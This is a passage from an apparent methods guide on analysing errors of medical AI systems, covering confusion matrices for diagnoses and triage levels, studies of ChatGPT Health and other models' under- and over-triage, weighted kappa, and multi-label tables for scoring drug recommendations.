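**The conditions share their symptoms.** Even a full description would not separate them, so the patient needs an examination or a test. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) gives this explanation for its system's errors on malaria, hepatitis B and viral fever, which all cause fever, fatigue and headache. The system was perfect on the other 11 of its 14 conditions. The paper goes too far in treating the confusion as a property of the diagnostic problem, since Ahmed's model got all ten malaria cases right, and so did CLIN-LLM. How easily a system confuses malaria depends partly on how the descriptions are written. A description that mentions chills returning every two days is much easier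 to classify than one that mentions only a fever.

**The system missed or misread a symptom that the patient stated.** This is a fault in the software. In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) sorted 113 wrong answers about maternal and child health and attributed 48.7% to missed critical information. They attributed another 31.9% to what they called underthinking, which they tried to fix by telling the model to match the severity of the condition more closely.

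**The patient never gave the decisive symptom.** Asking a question might prevent this error, since the symptom isn't in the text for the system to read. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, point out that patients often begin with something like "my belly feels weird". They test their system on simulated patients, each with a written profile based on hospital records, who describe their symptoms vaguely and give details from the profile when asked. A tester can easily find the cause of an error by checking whether the profile included the decisive symptom and whether the system asked about it.

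### Changing one symptom and running the case again

To tell these causes apart, a tester changes one symptom, leaves everything else the same, and reruns the case. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) lists six possible edits: negate a finding, remove it, insert one, intensify it, weaken it or replace it. The edit must not give away the answer. In an example from *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a patient reports only mild fatigue and nausea. The edit keeps both symptoms unchanged and adds a throbbing, one-sided headache that gets worse in light, without mentioning migraine.

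Take one of the nine invented heart failure patients whom the recommender labelled as having pneumonia. Breathlessness when lying flat would point toward heart failure. The tester checks whether the description mentions it, and then makes the edit that fits:

| In the description | Edit | New answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I sleep in the armchair now" | Reword: "I get breathless lying flat" | Heart failure | The system misread a stated symptom |
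| "I get breathless lying flat" | Remove it | Still pneumonia, with the same probability | The system gave a stated symptom no weight |
| Nothing, but the patient confirms it when asked | Add it | Heart failure | The decisive symptom was missing |
| Nothing, and the patient has no symptom that separates the two | None possible | – | The conditions share their symptoms |

Before concluding that the last row applies, the tester should check that clinicians who read the same text without seeing the system's answer also disagree about the diagnosis. If they all say heart failure, the system missed something. For the third row, the tester has to ask the patient or check the full record, because adding a symptom the patient never had shows only that the system can use that symptom.

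Removing symptoms one at a time shows which ones an answer depends on. Ahmed did this with four short descriptions written for the purpose. When "dry silvery scales peeling off" was removed from a description of psoriasis, the model's probability for psoriasis fell from over 99.99% to 0.12%, and its probability for impetigo rose to 99.59%. Impetigo is a fair guess for the remaining symptoms, an itchy, cracked rash that sometimes bleeds, but a doctor would not be nearly so sure. In the asthma and malaria descriptions, no single removal changed the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the remaining symptoms were enough. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the system ignored a symptom, and the tester may have to remove several together. Ahmed ran the test only on descriptions that the model had got right, so it doesn't explain any of the 11 errors.

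Testers should also run the same test on details that should not affect the diagnosis. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed irrelevant fields, marked them as unspecified or reversed them. For patients with a groin hernia, deleting the fields about skin and rashes could move a model's diagnosis away from skin disease or allergy and back toward the hernia. Testers should try both deleting "no recent travel" and changing it to "recent travel", since these are different edits.

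Some answers change for no medical reason. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) had a small language model sort 6,500 hospital discharge notes into 47 categories by main reason for admission. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the model chose the same category only 74.1% of the time. The instructions must therefore stay fixed during re-testing. The tester should also run the unchanged case several times, and once with an edit that ought not to affect the answer, to measure how much answers vary without a medical change.

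Paired cases can test the whole system for these confusions. The two cases in one *MedEinst* (2026) pair have identical symptoms and differ only in one line of the patient's history, which lists a collapsed lung in one case and a blood clot in a deep vein in the other. Adewuyi and colleagues had clinicians write 217 pairs, changing as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. GPT-5.4 got the first case right in 77.4% of pairs and both cases right in 57.6%. When the systems they tested got the first case right, they got the second wrong 20.3% to 50.4% of the time, depending on the system.

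Adewuyi and colleagues attribute these failures to fixation, meaning that a model keeps its first diagnosis when the facts have changed, but their counts give little support for that. A version of GPT-4o that looks up reference texts got both cases right in 94 pairs, only the first in 61, only the second in 36 and neither in 26. It failed the second case 39% of the time after getting the first right and 42% of the time after getting the first wrong, so the second cases seem to have been hard either way. Fixation would show up in a confusion matrix of the second cases as many answers in the column for the first case's diagnosis.

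The pairs exposed one fault in retrieval. When two descriptions differ by one detail, the search program scores them as almost identical and retrieves nearly the same reference texts for both. A detail that should change the diagnosis then has little effect on the texts the model receives. A tester can check for this by comparing the texts retrieved before and after changing that detail.

### Separating similarity from frequency

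Erbani and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an error cell can be large. The two conditions may be hard for the system to tell apart, or one of them may be common. A condition that is common in the test set has larger counts in its row. One that was common in the training data tends to have larger counts in its column, because the system learns to predict it too often. Row percentages correct for how common a condition is in the test set, but not for how common it was in the training data.

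Their remedy is bistochastic normalisation, which scales the table until every row and every column has the same total. Divide each cell by its row total, then each of the new cells by its column total. The second division upsets the rows, so go back and repeat both until the numbers settle. A cell of zero stays at zero however often it is divided, so Erbani and colleagues first add a small constant to every cell. For the invented cough table, the result in percentages is:

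| Correct answer | System: viral infection | System: pneumonia | System: heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 84 | 10 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 12 | 76 | 11 |
| Heart failure | 4 | 14 | 83 |

(Rounding puts some totals at 99 or 101.)

The system labeled 30% of heart failure patients as having pneumonia and 4% of pneumonia patients as having heart failure. After scaling, these rates are 14% and 11%. Most of the imbalance came from how often the system predicts each condition. It predicted pneumonia 59 times for 50 patients and heart failure only 22 times for 30. The system therefore has trouble distinguishing the two conditions, and it also favors pneumonia in unclear cases. More training examples of both conditions might help with the first fault, while the second calls for adjusting the system to predict heart failure more readily.

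In tests on image classifiers, Erbani and colleagues trained one model on balanced data and another on unbalanced data, then checked which way of scaling the second model's confusion matrix brought it closest to the first model's. Bistochastic normalisation brought it closest. With moderate or severe imbalance, its median overlap was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the other methods, and up to 19 points higher in the most extreme setting. The images were of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects, so how well the method works on diagnoses is still unknown.

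The percentages in the scaled table are not the rates observed in patients. The system's sensitivity for heart failure is 60%, not the 83% shown in the scaled table. It missed 12 of the 30 heart failure patients, whereas a sensitivity of 83% would mean missing about five. Scaling also magnifies small counts. The 11% for pneumonia labelled as heart failure is based on two patients, and it would be about 7% if the system had labelled one of them correctly.

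Scaling distorts one-way errors the most. In a table of two conditions, it always makes the two error cells equal, whatever the original counts. In a larger table, it shrinks an error almost to zero if no other errors lead back from the wrong label to the correct one, either directly or through other conditions. Ahmed's model labelled a peptic ulcer as acid reflux but never mislabelled anything as a peptic ulcer, so scaling would nearly erase that error. In all, it would nearly erase nine of the 11 errors, leaving only the two between dengue and typhoid.

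## Finding where the system misjudges urgency

Urgency levels, unlike conditions, have a natural order, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department. If the rows and columns of a confusion matrix both run from least to most urgent, the table shows the direction of every error. Cells to the left of the diagonal hold under-triage, where the system's advice is less urgent than the reference answer, and cells to the right hold over-triage, where it is more urgent. A cell's distance from the diagonal shows how many levels the system was off by.

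Under-triage can delay treatment that a patient needs within hours. Over-triage mostly wastes time and money and causes worry, although enough of it fills emergency departments with people who don't need them. A tester should therefore count the two separately for each row of the matrix, because under-triaging an emergency is more dangerous than telling someone to skip a routine appointment.

### The ChatGPT Health test

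OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later and describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 patient scenarios, each as two vignettes (short written cases). One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and oxygen levels. They varied the patient's race and sex, a remark from a friend or relative, and an obstacle to getting care. With 16 variants of each vignette, the test produced 960 responses.

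Three doctors set the correct level for each vignette, using guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and the 480 responses to those give this table:

| Correct level | Under-triage | Correct | Over-triage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | – | 45 | 83 | 128 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 119 | 1 | 128 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 2 | 123 | 35 | 160 |
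| Go to the emergency department | 33 | 31 | – | 64 |
| Total | 43 | 318 | 119 | 480 |

Most of these counts each come from a single cell of the full matrix. In all 33 under-triaged emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The 35 over-triaged responses in the row above must have recommended the emergency department. Of the 83 in the top row, most recommended care "within weeks" and none recommended the emergency department.

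Overall accuracy was 66%, but it ranged from 93% for "within weeks" to 48% for emergencies and 35% for home care. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to a pull toward the middle of the scale. Only the two middle rows can test that explanation, because errors in the top and bottom rows can only move inward. Of the 46 errors in the middle rows, 43 moved outward, eight to "monitor at home" and 35 to the emergency department. It is more accurate to say that the system had trouble telling emergencies from cases that could wait a day or two. It sent 52% of emergencies to the 24–48-hour level and 22% of the 24–48-hour cases to the emergency department.

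A few scenarios account for much of the over-triage. Of the 35 responses that wrongly advised the emergency department, 22 were for one patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The correct diagnosis was Bell's palsy, which can wait a day, but a stroke can look similar. In the top row, 31 of the 83 responses were for a young adult with rectal bleeding.

Some of these errors may lie in the reference answers. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 95% of responses to home-care cases when it had only symptoms, and in 34% when it also had findings. In one sore throat case, the fuller vignette included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, and all 16 responses were correct. The researchers removed the test result from the symptom-only version but kept the "home" label, and 13 of 16 responses to that version advised seeing a doctor, often to check for strep.

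For the other half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels. Only three of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the accepted range. But where both "within 24–48 hours" and the emergency department were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. These choices weren't errors, but they show a tendency toward less urgent advice across 12 scenarios, far more scenarios than the emergency row contains.

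A friend's remark, such as "it's nothing serious", also mainly affected these borderline cases. The advice shifted to another level in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% of those without. According to the paper's abstract, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but the count was only 21 of 40. Some of the remarks were false alarms instead of false reassurance. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark than without.

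### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa, which counts larger errors more heavily, has this formula:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between the system's level and the reference level. D_e is the average distance expected by chance with the same row and column totals. The tester can measure distance as the number of levels between the two (linear weights) or as the square of that number (quadratic weights). Squaring makes large errors count for much more.

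To work this out for ChatGPT Health, assume that all its errors were one level, as most of them were. Its answers then total 53 for home, 204 for weeks, 157 for 24–48 hours and 66 for emergency. The 162 errors add up to a distance of 162 levels, against 504 expected by chance:

| Version of kappa | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | (0.663 − 0.270) / (1 − 0.270) | 0.54 |
| Linear weights | 1 − 162/504 | 0.68 |
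| Quadratic weights | 1 − 162/861 | 0.81 |

The same table gives three quite different scores depending on the weights, so a reported weighted kappa means little unless the study also reports its weights. A widely used scale counts anything above 0.8 as almost perfect agreement, yet the system here reaches 0.81 even though it under-triaged half the emergencies.

Weighted kappa also doesn't reflect the direction of errors. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns turns every under-triage into an over-triage of the same size without changing the score. Weighted kappa is a reasonable summary of how closely a system follows an ordered scale, but it can't replace the count of under-triaged emergencies.

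### Opening the worst cell

The 33 under-triaged emergencies come from only two patients. One was having an asthma attack. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can occur in people with diabetes. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the counts for each, along with four textbook emergencies that the researchers added later:

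| Patient | Symptoms only | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 under-triaged | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triage errors. Excluding that patient lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 16% (5 of 32). Keeping the asthma patient and adding the four textbook emergencies gives a rate of 17% (33 of 192). However, the added cases ran on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and ChatGPT Health may have changed by then.

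The reviewers saw the problem before publication. In the *Peer Review File*, one of them points out that the system isn't truly tested 960 times if the variations hardly affect its answers. (A later section deals with repeated runs of one case.)

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the fuller vignette, peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 62% of the patient's best. Blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly high. Ramaswamy and colleagues read these findings together as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail.

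In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted it on the grounds that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient could still speak in full sentences. For diabetic ketoacidosis, it named the condition, described it as early or mild, and still advised a visit within 24–48 hours. In several of those explanations, it described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

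A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the counts are better evidence. Adding the findings reduced under-triage of asthma only from 15 responses to 13, and it raised under-triage of ketoacidosis from none to five. However, the findings were added together and included both worrying and reassuring results. To measure how much the carbon dioxide result affected the answers, a tester would add it alone and rerun the case.

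Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. The counts are consistent with this conclusion, but two patients are weak evidence for a general rule.

The urgency table doesn't show when a safety feature fails to appear. ChatGPT Health, for example, can show a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it gave the same urgency level in all 32 responses, but the banner appeared only when the vignette left out test results. It appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only vignette and in none of the 16 responses to the vignette that included normal blood test results. Any such safety feature needs its own table, with "should appear" and "did appear" as the rows and columns.

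### How the answer format changes the count

The test prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. According to the doctors' magazine Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

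Their first study gave five models 17 new scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free-text answers. On one asthma case, they kept the content the same and changed only the form of the answer, with 25 runs of each:

| Model | Sent to emergency department, forced letter | Sent to emergency department, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
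| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

These results suggest that forcing a system to answer with a single letter can cause under-triage. But the scenarios were new ones written by language models under a doctor's direction, and the main comparison changed several things at once.

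The second study fixed both problems and got the opposite result. It tested six models on the 60 original vignettes in four formats, using the basic variant, which had no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care. A doctor checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the facts and urgency of the originals.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
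|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points. On the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, under-triage was three times as common with patient-style free text as with the original prompt.

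Much of the increase came from converting free-text answers to letters. For the ketoacidosis patient with symptoms only, the models typically answered that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two other language models judged these answers, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. The four-level scale has nothing between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges usually scored "be seen today" as "within 24–48 hours". One judge gave that score to nine of the 12 answers and the other gave it to six. When the models being tested had to answer the same message with one letter, all 12 chose the emergency department.

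In the confusion matrix, those six to nine answers move from the diagonal into the most worrying cell, where they look the same as advice to book an appointment for tomorrow. A tester can avoid this by adding a level for same-day care and recording, beside each level, any condition that would make the advice more urgent. Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found such conditions in 60% of the free-text answers, and 37% of the answers included a question for the patient. They recommend a further test with scripted patient replies, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

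Even the length of an answer can affect its accuracy. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) gave the vignettes to four small open models and then limited their explanations to two or three sentences. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 7B's fell from 50.0% to 29.5%.

### What survives of each claim

Even if the answer format had no effect, the 52% would not be a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it describes only two patients. The rate also depends on the denominator. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 52% of its responses to emergencies but in 9% of its responses to all clear cases. Marimuthu and colleagues counted one answer for each of 78 vignettes, including the textbook emergencies, and found 5.1% under-triaged and 10.3% over-triaged.

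The evidence for the asthma failure is stronger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other models the fuller asthma vignette with the original prompt, including its forced letter answer, and the models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health chose it in three of its 16 variants. The forced letter alone can't explain that difference. The symptoms-only version was hard for every model, and with the original prompt they chose the emergency department in only four of 12 runs. Here the reference answer is open to doubt, because the three doctors in the original study thought this patient clearly needed an emergency department, but the doctor who audited the judges (a co-author) did not. A tester could score this vignette both ways, as with the strict and lenient tables for pneumonia.

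Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their rates with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same basic variants, where it under-triaged one of four. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it is, because the basic variant was the only one of 16 that it got right for the symptoms-only asthma patient.

The variants also matter for other models. When the researchers ran all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in seven of 16 for asthma and nine for ketoacidosis, and did worse when the variant included a friend's remark. Testing only the basic variant would have missed some of these differences.

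Their evidence shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the format, though not that the models' advice stayed the same. A study that uses only one format can't show how much the format matters. At one point they call the advice identical across formats, but they concede in the limitations section that the recommendations themselves may have changed. The models wrote a new answer each time. The paper's earlier title was "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure", and the current title replaces "not" with "not only".

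### Newer models on respiratory and urological cases

Two studies from late 2026 let models answer in free text and had specialists assign the urgency levels. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in July 2026 on 150 respiratory questions, 50 of which described emergencies. It used a five-level urgency scale that included a level for same-day care. Under a rule set beforehand, reviewers scored the recommendation that applied to the symptoms in the question and ignored advice that was conditional on anything else.

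| Model | Under-triage, all 150 | Over-triage, all 150 | Under-triage, 50 emergencies | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 7 | 8 | 4 (8%) | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 10 | 8 (16%) | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 11 | 11 (22%) | 0.84 |

Grok 4.1 under-triaged more than one in five emergencies but still had a weighted kappa above 0.8. The extra level also makes the errors easier to interpret. Xiao and colleagues classed one of ChatGPT-5.5's four under-triage errors as severe, along with three of Gemini's eight and five of Grok's 11. The rest were one level too low, which on this scale means same-day care instead of emergency care.

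The emergency counts don't add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable level for 42 of the 50 emergencies and under-triaged four. The other four can't be over-triage, since no level is more urgent, and the model failed to give a recommendation only twice in all 150 questions. At least two of its answers are therefore unexplained, as are at least three from Gemini 3.5 Flash and at least two from Grok 4.1. If those answers were under-triage, the under-triage rates in the table are too low. A published confusion matrix would show how they were classified.

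*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Chinese on 15 August 2026. Each model triaged 50 vignettes three times, to the emergency department, a routine appointment or home. Half the vignettes were emergencies, so each model gave 75 responses to emergencies.

| Model | Correct, of 150 | Under-triage | Over-triage | Emergencies under-triaged, of 75 | Weighted kappa |
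|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 141 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 137 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 133 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Ant Afu | 133 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 121 | 13 | 16 | 5 | 0.84 |

Kimi 3.0 and Ant Afu have the same accuracy and almost the same weighted kappa, but Kimi under-triaged more than twice as often. Of the 44 under-triaged responses, six involved emergencies. In the other 38, the model told someone who needed a routine appointment to stay at home. No difference in accuracy between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

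These kappas are not directly comparable with those of other studies because Xiao and colleagues do not state which weights they used. The counts for Qwen 3.8-MAX reproduce its score only with quadratic weights. Linear weights would give 0.93.

Cai and colleagues point out that always advising the emergency department would be 50% accurate on their vignettes and miss no emergencies. The four models that also caught all 75 emergency responses wrongly sent at most three of the 75 other responses to the emergency department. The models had more trouble recognising when a patient could stay at home, with sensitivity for that level ranging from 51.5% to 87.9%.

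One of Claude Opus 4.8's errors resembles the asthma case. The patient was 58, had diabetes, and described numbness and swelling around the perineum with a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs urgent surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and advised a routine visit "today or tomorrow". It advised going to the emergency department only if the temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or substantial pain developed.

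Fraile Navarro and colleagues often consider this kind of conditional advice a sensible first reply. The two urologists judged it unsafe because the patient already needed emergency care, even without much pain or fever. When reviewers find conditional advice in the under-triage cells, they should therefore check the condition against the case. "Go now if your ketones are high" would send a patient with ketoacidosis to hospital as soon as they checked, but waiting for severe pain could delay treatment for a patient with Fournier gangrene by hours.

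## Building the table when the answer is a set of drugs

A condition or an urgency level is a single answer, so each case goes into one cell. A prescription usually contains several drugs, and some can be right while others are wrong. Take one of the 18 invented heart failure patients whom the recommender diagnosed correctly, and suppose that this patient also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The two lists of drugs are invented too:

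| | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Reference | Apixaban (prevents clots), ramipril (for heart failure and blood pressure), furosemide (a diuretic) |
| System | Furosemide, aspirin, amlodipine (for blood pressure) |

Furosemide is right. The system left out apixaban and ramipril, which makes two omissions, and added aspirin and amlodipine, which makes two commissions.

In an ordinary confusion matrix, every error cell records both an omission and a commission. For example, a heart failure patient labelled as having pneumonia counts as one missed heart failure and one false pneumonia. *Multi-Class Confusion Matrices*, a user guide from the data-labelling company Centaur Labs, explains that a single table works only if the two errors always occur together. With prescriptions they often don't, because a system can leave out a drug without adding another, or the reverse. Even when both errors occur, as here,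 nothing in the two lists links the missing apixaban to the aspirin or the amlodipine.

Treating every combination of drugs as its own category would solve this in theory, but the table grows quickly with the number of drugs. *Open Evaluation Tool for Layout Analysis of Document Images* (2017) gives the size as 2^(2n) cells for n labels, because there are 2^n combinations for the rows and as many for the columns. The five drugs in the example would need 1,024 cells.

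Experts consulted for *MLMC* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing classifiers, also considered keeping only the most important label from the reference and from the system's list. If these were apixaban and furosemide respectively, the table would show furosemide recommended in place of apixaban, although the patient needed both.

### Scoring the overlap

Papers on drug recommenders usually score how much the two lists overlap. With R for the reference list and S for the system's list, the Jaccard overlap is the number of drugs in both lists divided by the number in either:

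J = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S| = 1/5 = 0.20

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Here both are 1/3, so F1 is also 1/3. For any one patient, F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so either score can be calculated from the other if the tester matches drugs the same way for both.

Jaccard's main advantage over accuracy is that it leaves out the drugs that neither list contains. If the system chooses from 131 drugs, its list matches the reference on 127 of them (furosemide and the 126 that neither list includes), so its accuracy is 97% even though the patient got only one of three needed drugs.

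The score says nothing about which drugs were wrong. Adding two vitamins in place of aspirin and amlodipine would also give 0.20.

### One table per drug

The simplest way to keep the detail is to build a two-by-two table for each drug. Write y = 1 if the reference list for a patient contains the drug and 0 if it doesn't, and s = 1 or 0 for the system's list in the same way. Then add up over all patients:

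- Correctly proposed: Σ y × s
- Omissions: Σ y × (1 − s)
- Commissions: Σ (1 − y) × s
- Correctly left out: Σ (1 − y) × (1 − s)

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) defines the counts this way and extends them to answers that are only partly true. The scikit-learn function `sklearn.metrics.multilabel_confusion_matrix` produces one such table per label or, optionally, one per patient.

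Suppose that eight of the 18 invented patients need apixaban:

| | System: no apixaban | System: apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: no apixaban | 9 | 1 |
| Reference: apixaban | 3 | 5 |

The sensitivity for apixaban is 5/8, or 63%, and the specificity is 9/10. A tester can see from these figures that the system often fails to recommend apixaban when it should, and can check every other drug on the list the same way.

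These tables can't show what the three patients without apixaban got instead. Suppose the aspirin table has three commissions. These might be the same three patients, who got aspirin when they needed apixaban, or three others who got aspirin on top of apixaban, which raises the risk of bleeding. Both tables would be identical in either case, but the two errors need different fixes.

### Pairing missed drugs with wrong ones

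Several methods are designed to restore the link. *MLCM* (Heydarian and colleagues, 2022) keeps a single table and adds one row and one column. *Deep learning enhanced mixed integer optimization* (2024) uses this layout and describes the column as the place for labels the classifier failed to predict and the row as the place for "no true label". Heydarian and colleagues base their counting on three categories of problem and demonstrate the method on heart tracings and film posters.

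The table can record a prescription with both missed and wrong drugs in two simple ways. One rule puts every missed drug in the extra column and every wrong drug in the extra row. This is accurate but records no substitutions. Another rule pairs every missed drug with every wrong one. For the invented patient, that gives four substitutions when at most two can have happened. The overcount grows with longer lists, and five missed drugs and five wrong ones would fill 25 cells. A report that uses such a table should therefore include its counting rule.

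In *Comments on “MLCM”*, Krstinic, Seric and Slapnicar (2023) dispute, among other things, the statement that no work similar to the method existed. Two of the three had helped develop an earlier matrix for the same purpose, described in *Multi-label Classifier Performance Evaluation with Confusion Matrix* (Krstinić, Braović and colleagues, 2020).

*Multi-Label Confusion Tensor* (Krstinic, Kuzmanic Skelin and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the single table. Centaur Labs uses a version with one table for commissions and one for omissions. In the commission table, each wrong drug gets a mark against every drug in the reference list. If the system wrongly proposes aspirin and the reference list is apixaban, ramipril and furosemide, aspirin gets a mark in all three rows, even though the system got furosemide right. In the omission table, each missed drug gets a mark against every drug the system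 proposed. The marks in both tables show which drugs tend to appear together when an error occurs, not which drug was substituted for another. The omission table also needs a "nothing proposed" column to record missed drugs when the system's list is empty.

In *Confusion Matrices*, Erbani, Portier and colleagues (2024) derive their table from the principles of optimal transport and maximum entropy. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving as little as possible. Maximum entropy spreads the counts evenly when nothing favours one arrangement over another. When each case has a single label, the table is identical to the ordinary confusion matrix.

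To apply these principles to the invented patient in the simplest way, give each drug an equal share of its list, here 1/3, and treat every mismatch as equally bad. Let r and s be a drug's shares in the reference and in the system's list, and let m be the smaller of the two. The shared part m stays on the diagonal. The rest goes to the error cells:

cell(i, j) = (r_i − m_i) × (s_j − m_j) / (1 − Σm)

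For apixaban and aspirin this is (1/3 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/6. Each patient's table adds up to 1, so a patient on twelve drugs counts no more than a patient on two.

Equal shares give wrong results when the lists differ in length. If the system had proposed only furosemide, the formula would put 1/3 in the cell for apixaban replaced by furosemide and 1/3 in the cell for ramipril replaced by furosemide. Padding the shorter list with "no drug" entries prevents this.

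All of these methods treat drugs as bare labels, and a pharmacist would not. Aspirin and apixaban both act against clots, while ramipril and amlodipine both lower blood pressure, so the likely substitutions are obvious. Turki, Hadj Taieb and Ben Aouicha (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Construction of Confusion Matrices for Multi-Label Classification Algorithms using Semantic Similarity*, build this kind of knowledge into the table by matching expected labels to predicted ones according to how close they are in meaning. For drugs, a tester can do it in three steps:

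1. Put the drugs that appear in both lists on the diagonal.
2. Pair each remaining missed drug with a wrong drug that serves the same purpose.
3. Put whatever is left in the extra row or column.

*Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) similarly counts a prediction as a false positive when no correct labels remain to match it with.

The next table shows what four of the rules record for the invented patient. "Nothing" stands for the extra row or column.

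| Reference drug → system's drug | Unmatched drugs in extra row and column | Every possible pair | Transport, equal shares | Pairing by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide → furosemide | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Apixaban → aspirin | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Apixaban → amlodipine | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ramipril → aspirin | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ramipril → amlodipine | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Apixaban → nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
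| Ramipril → nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing → aspirin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing → amlodipine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairing by purpose gives the most useful table, but each pair is still a guess. The system may have proposed aspirin for another reason, such as suspected coronary disease, without evaluating an anticoagulant at all. A reviewer has to open the case to find out.

### Ingredient, class or brand

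Before building these tables, the tester has to decide when two drugs count as the same. Brand names usually make distinctions that are too fine. In *DIALMED*, He, Han and colleagues (2022) built a data set from 11,996 online consultations in China, in which doctors used trade names, generic names and everyday names for the same drug. The researchers merged these names, so that omeprazole tablets and enteric-coated omeprazole tablets both became omeprazole. Otherwise, a system could be marked wrong for naming the same drug from a different maker.

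Brand names can also be misleading. In this data set, "Tylenol" refers to cold remedies with four ingredients, whereas plain Tylenol in the United States contains only one of them, acetaminophen. Splitting combination products into their ingredients avoids that confusion. The brand does matter for a few drugs, such as tacrolimus, where switching a transplant patient between brands requires supervision because the body may absorb each brand differently.

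Classes are coarser than ingredients. The usual scheme is the ATC (Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical) classification, which has five levels, from the part of the body down to the ingredient. The invented patient's score depends heavily on which level the tester picks:

| ATC level | Reference | System | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (body system) | Blood; heart and circulation | Blood; heart and circulation | 2/2 = 1.00 |
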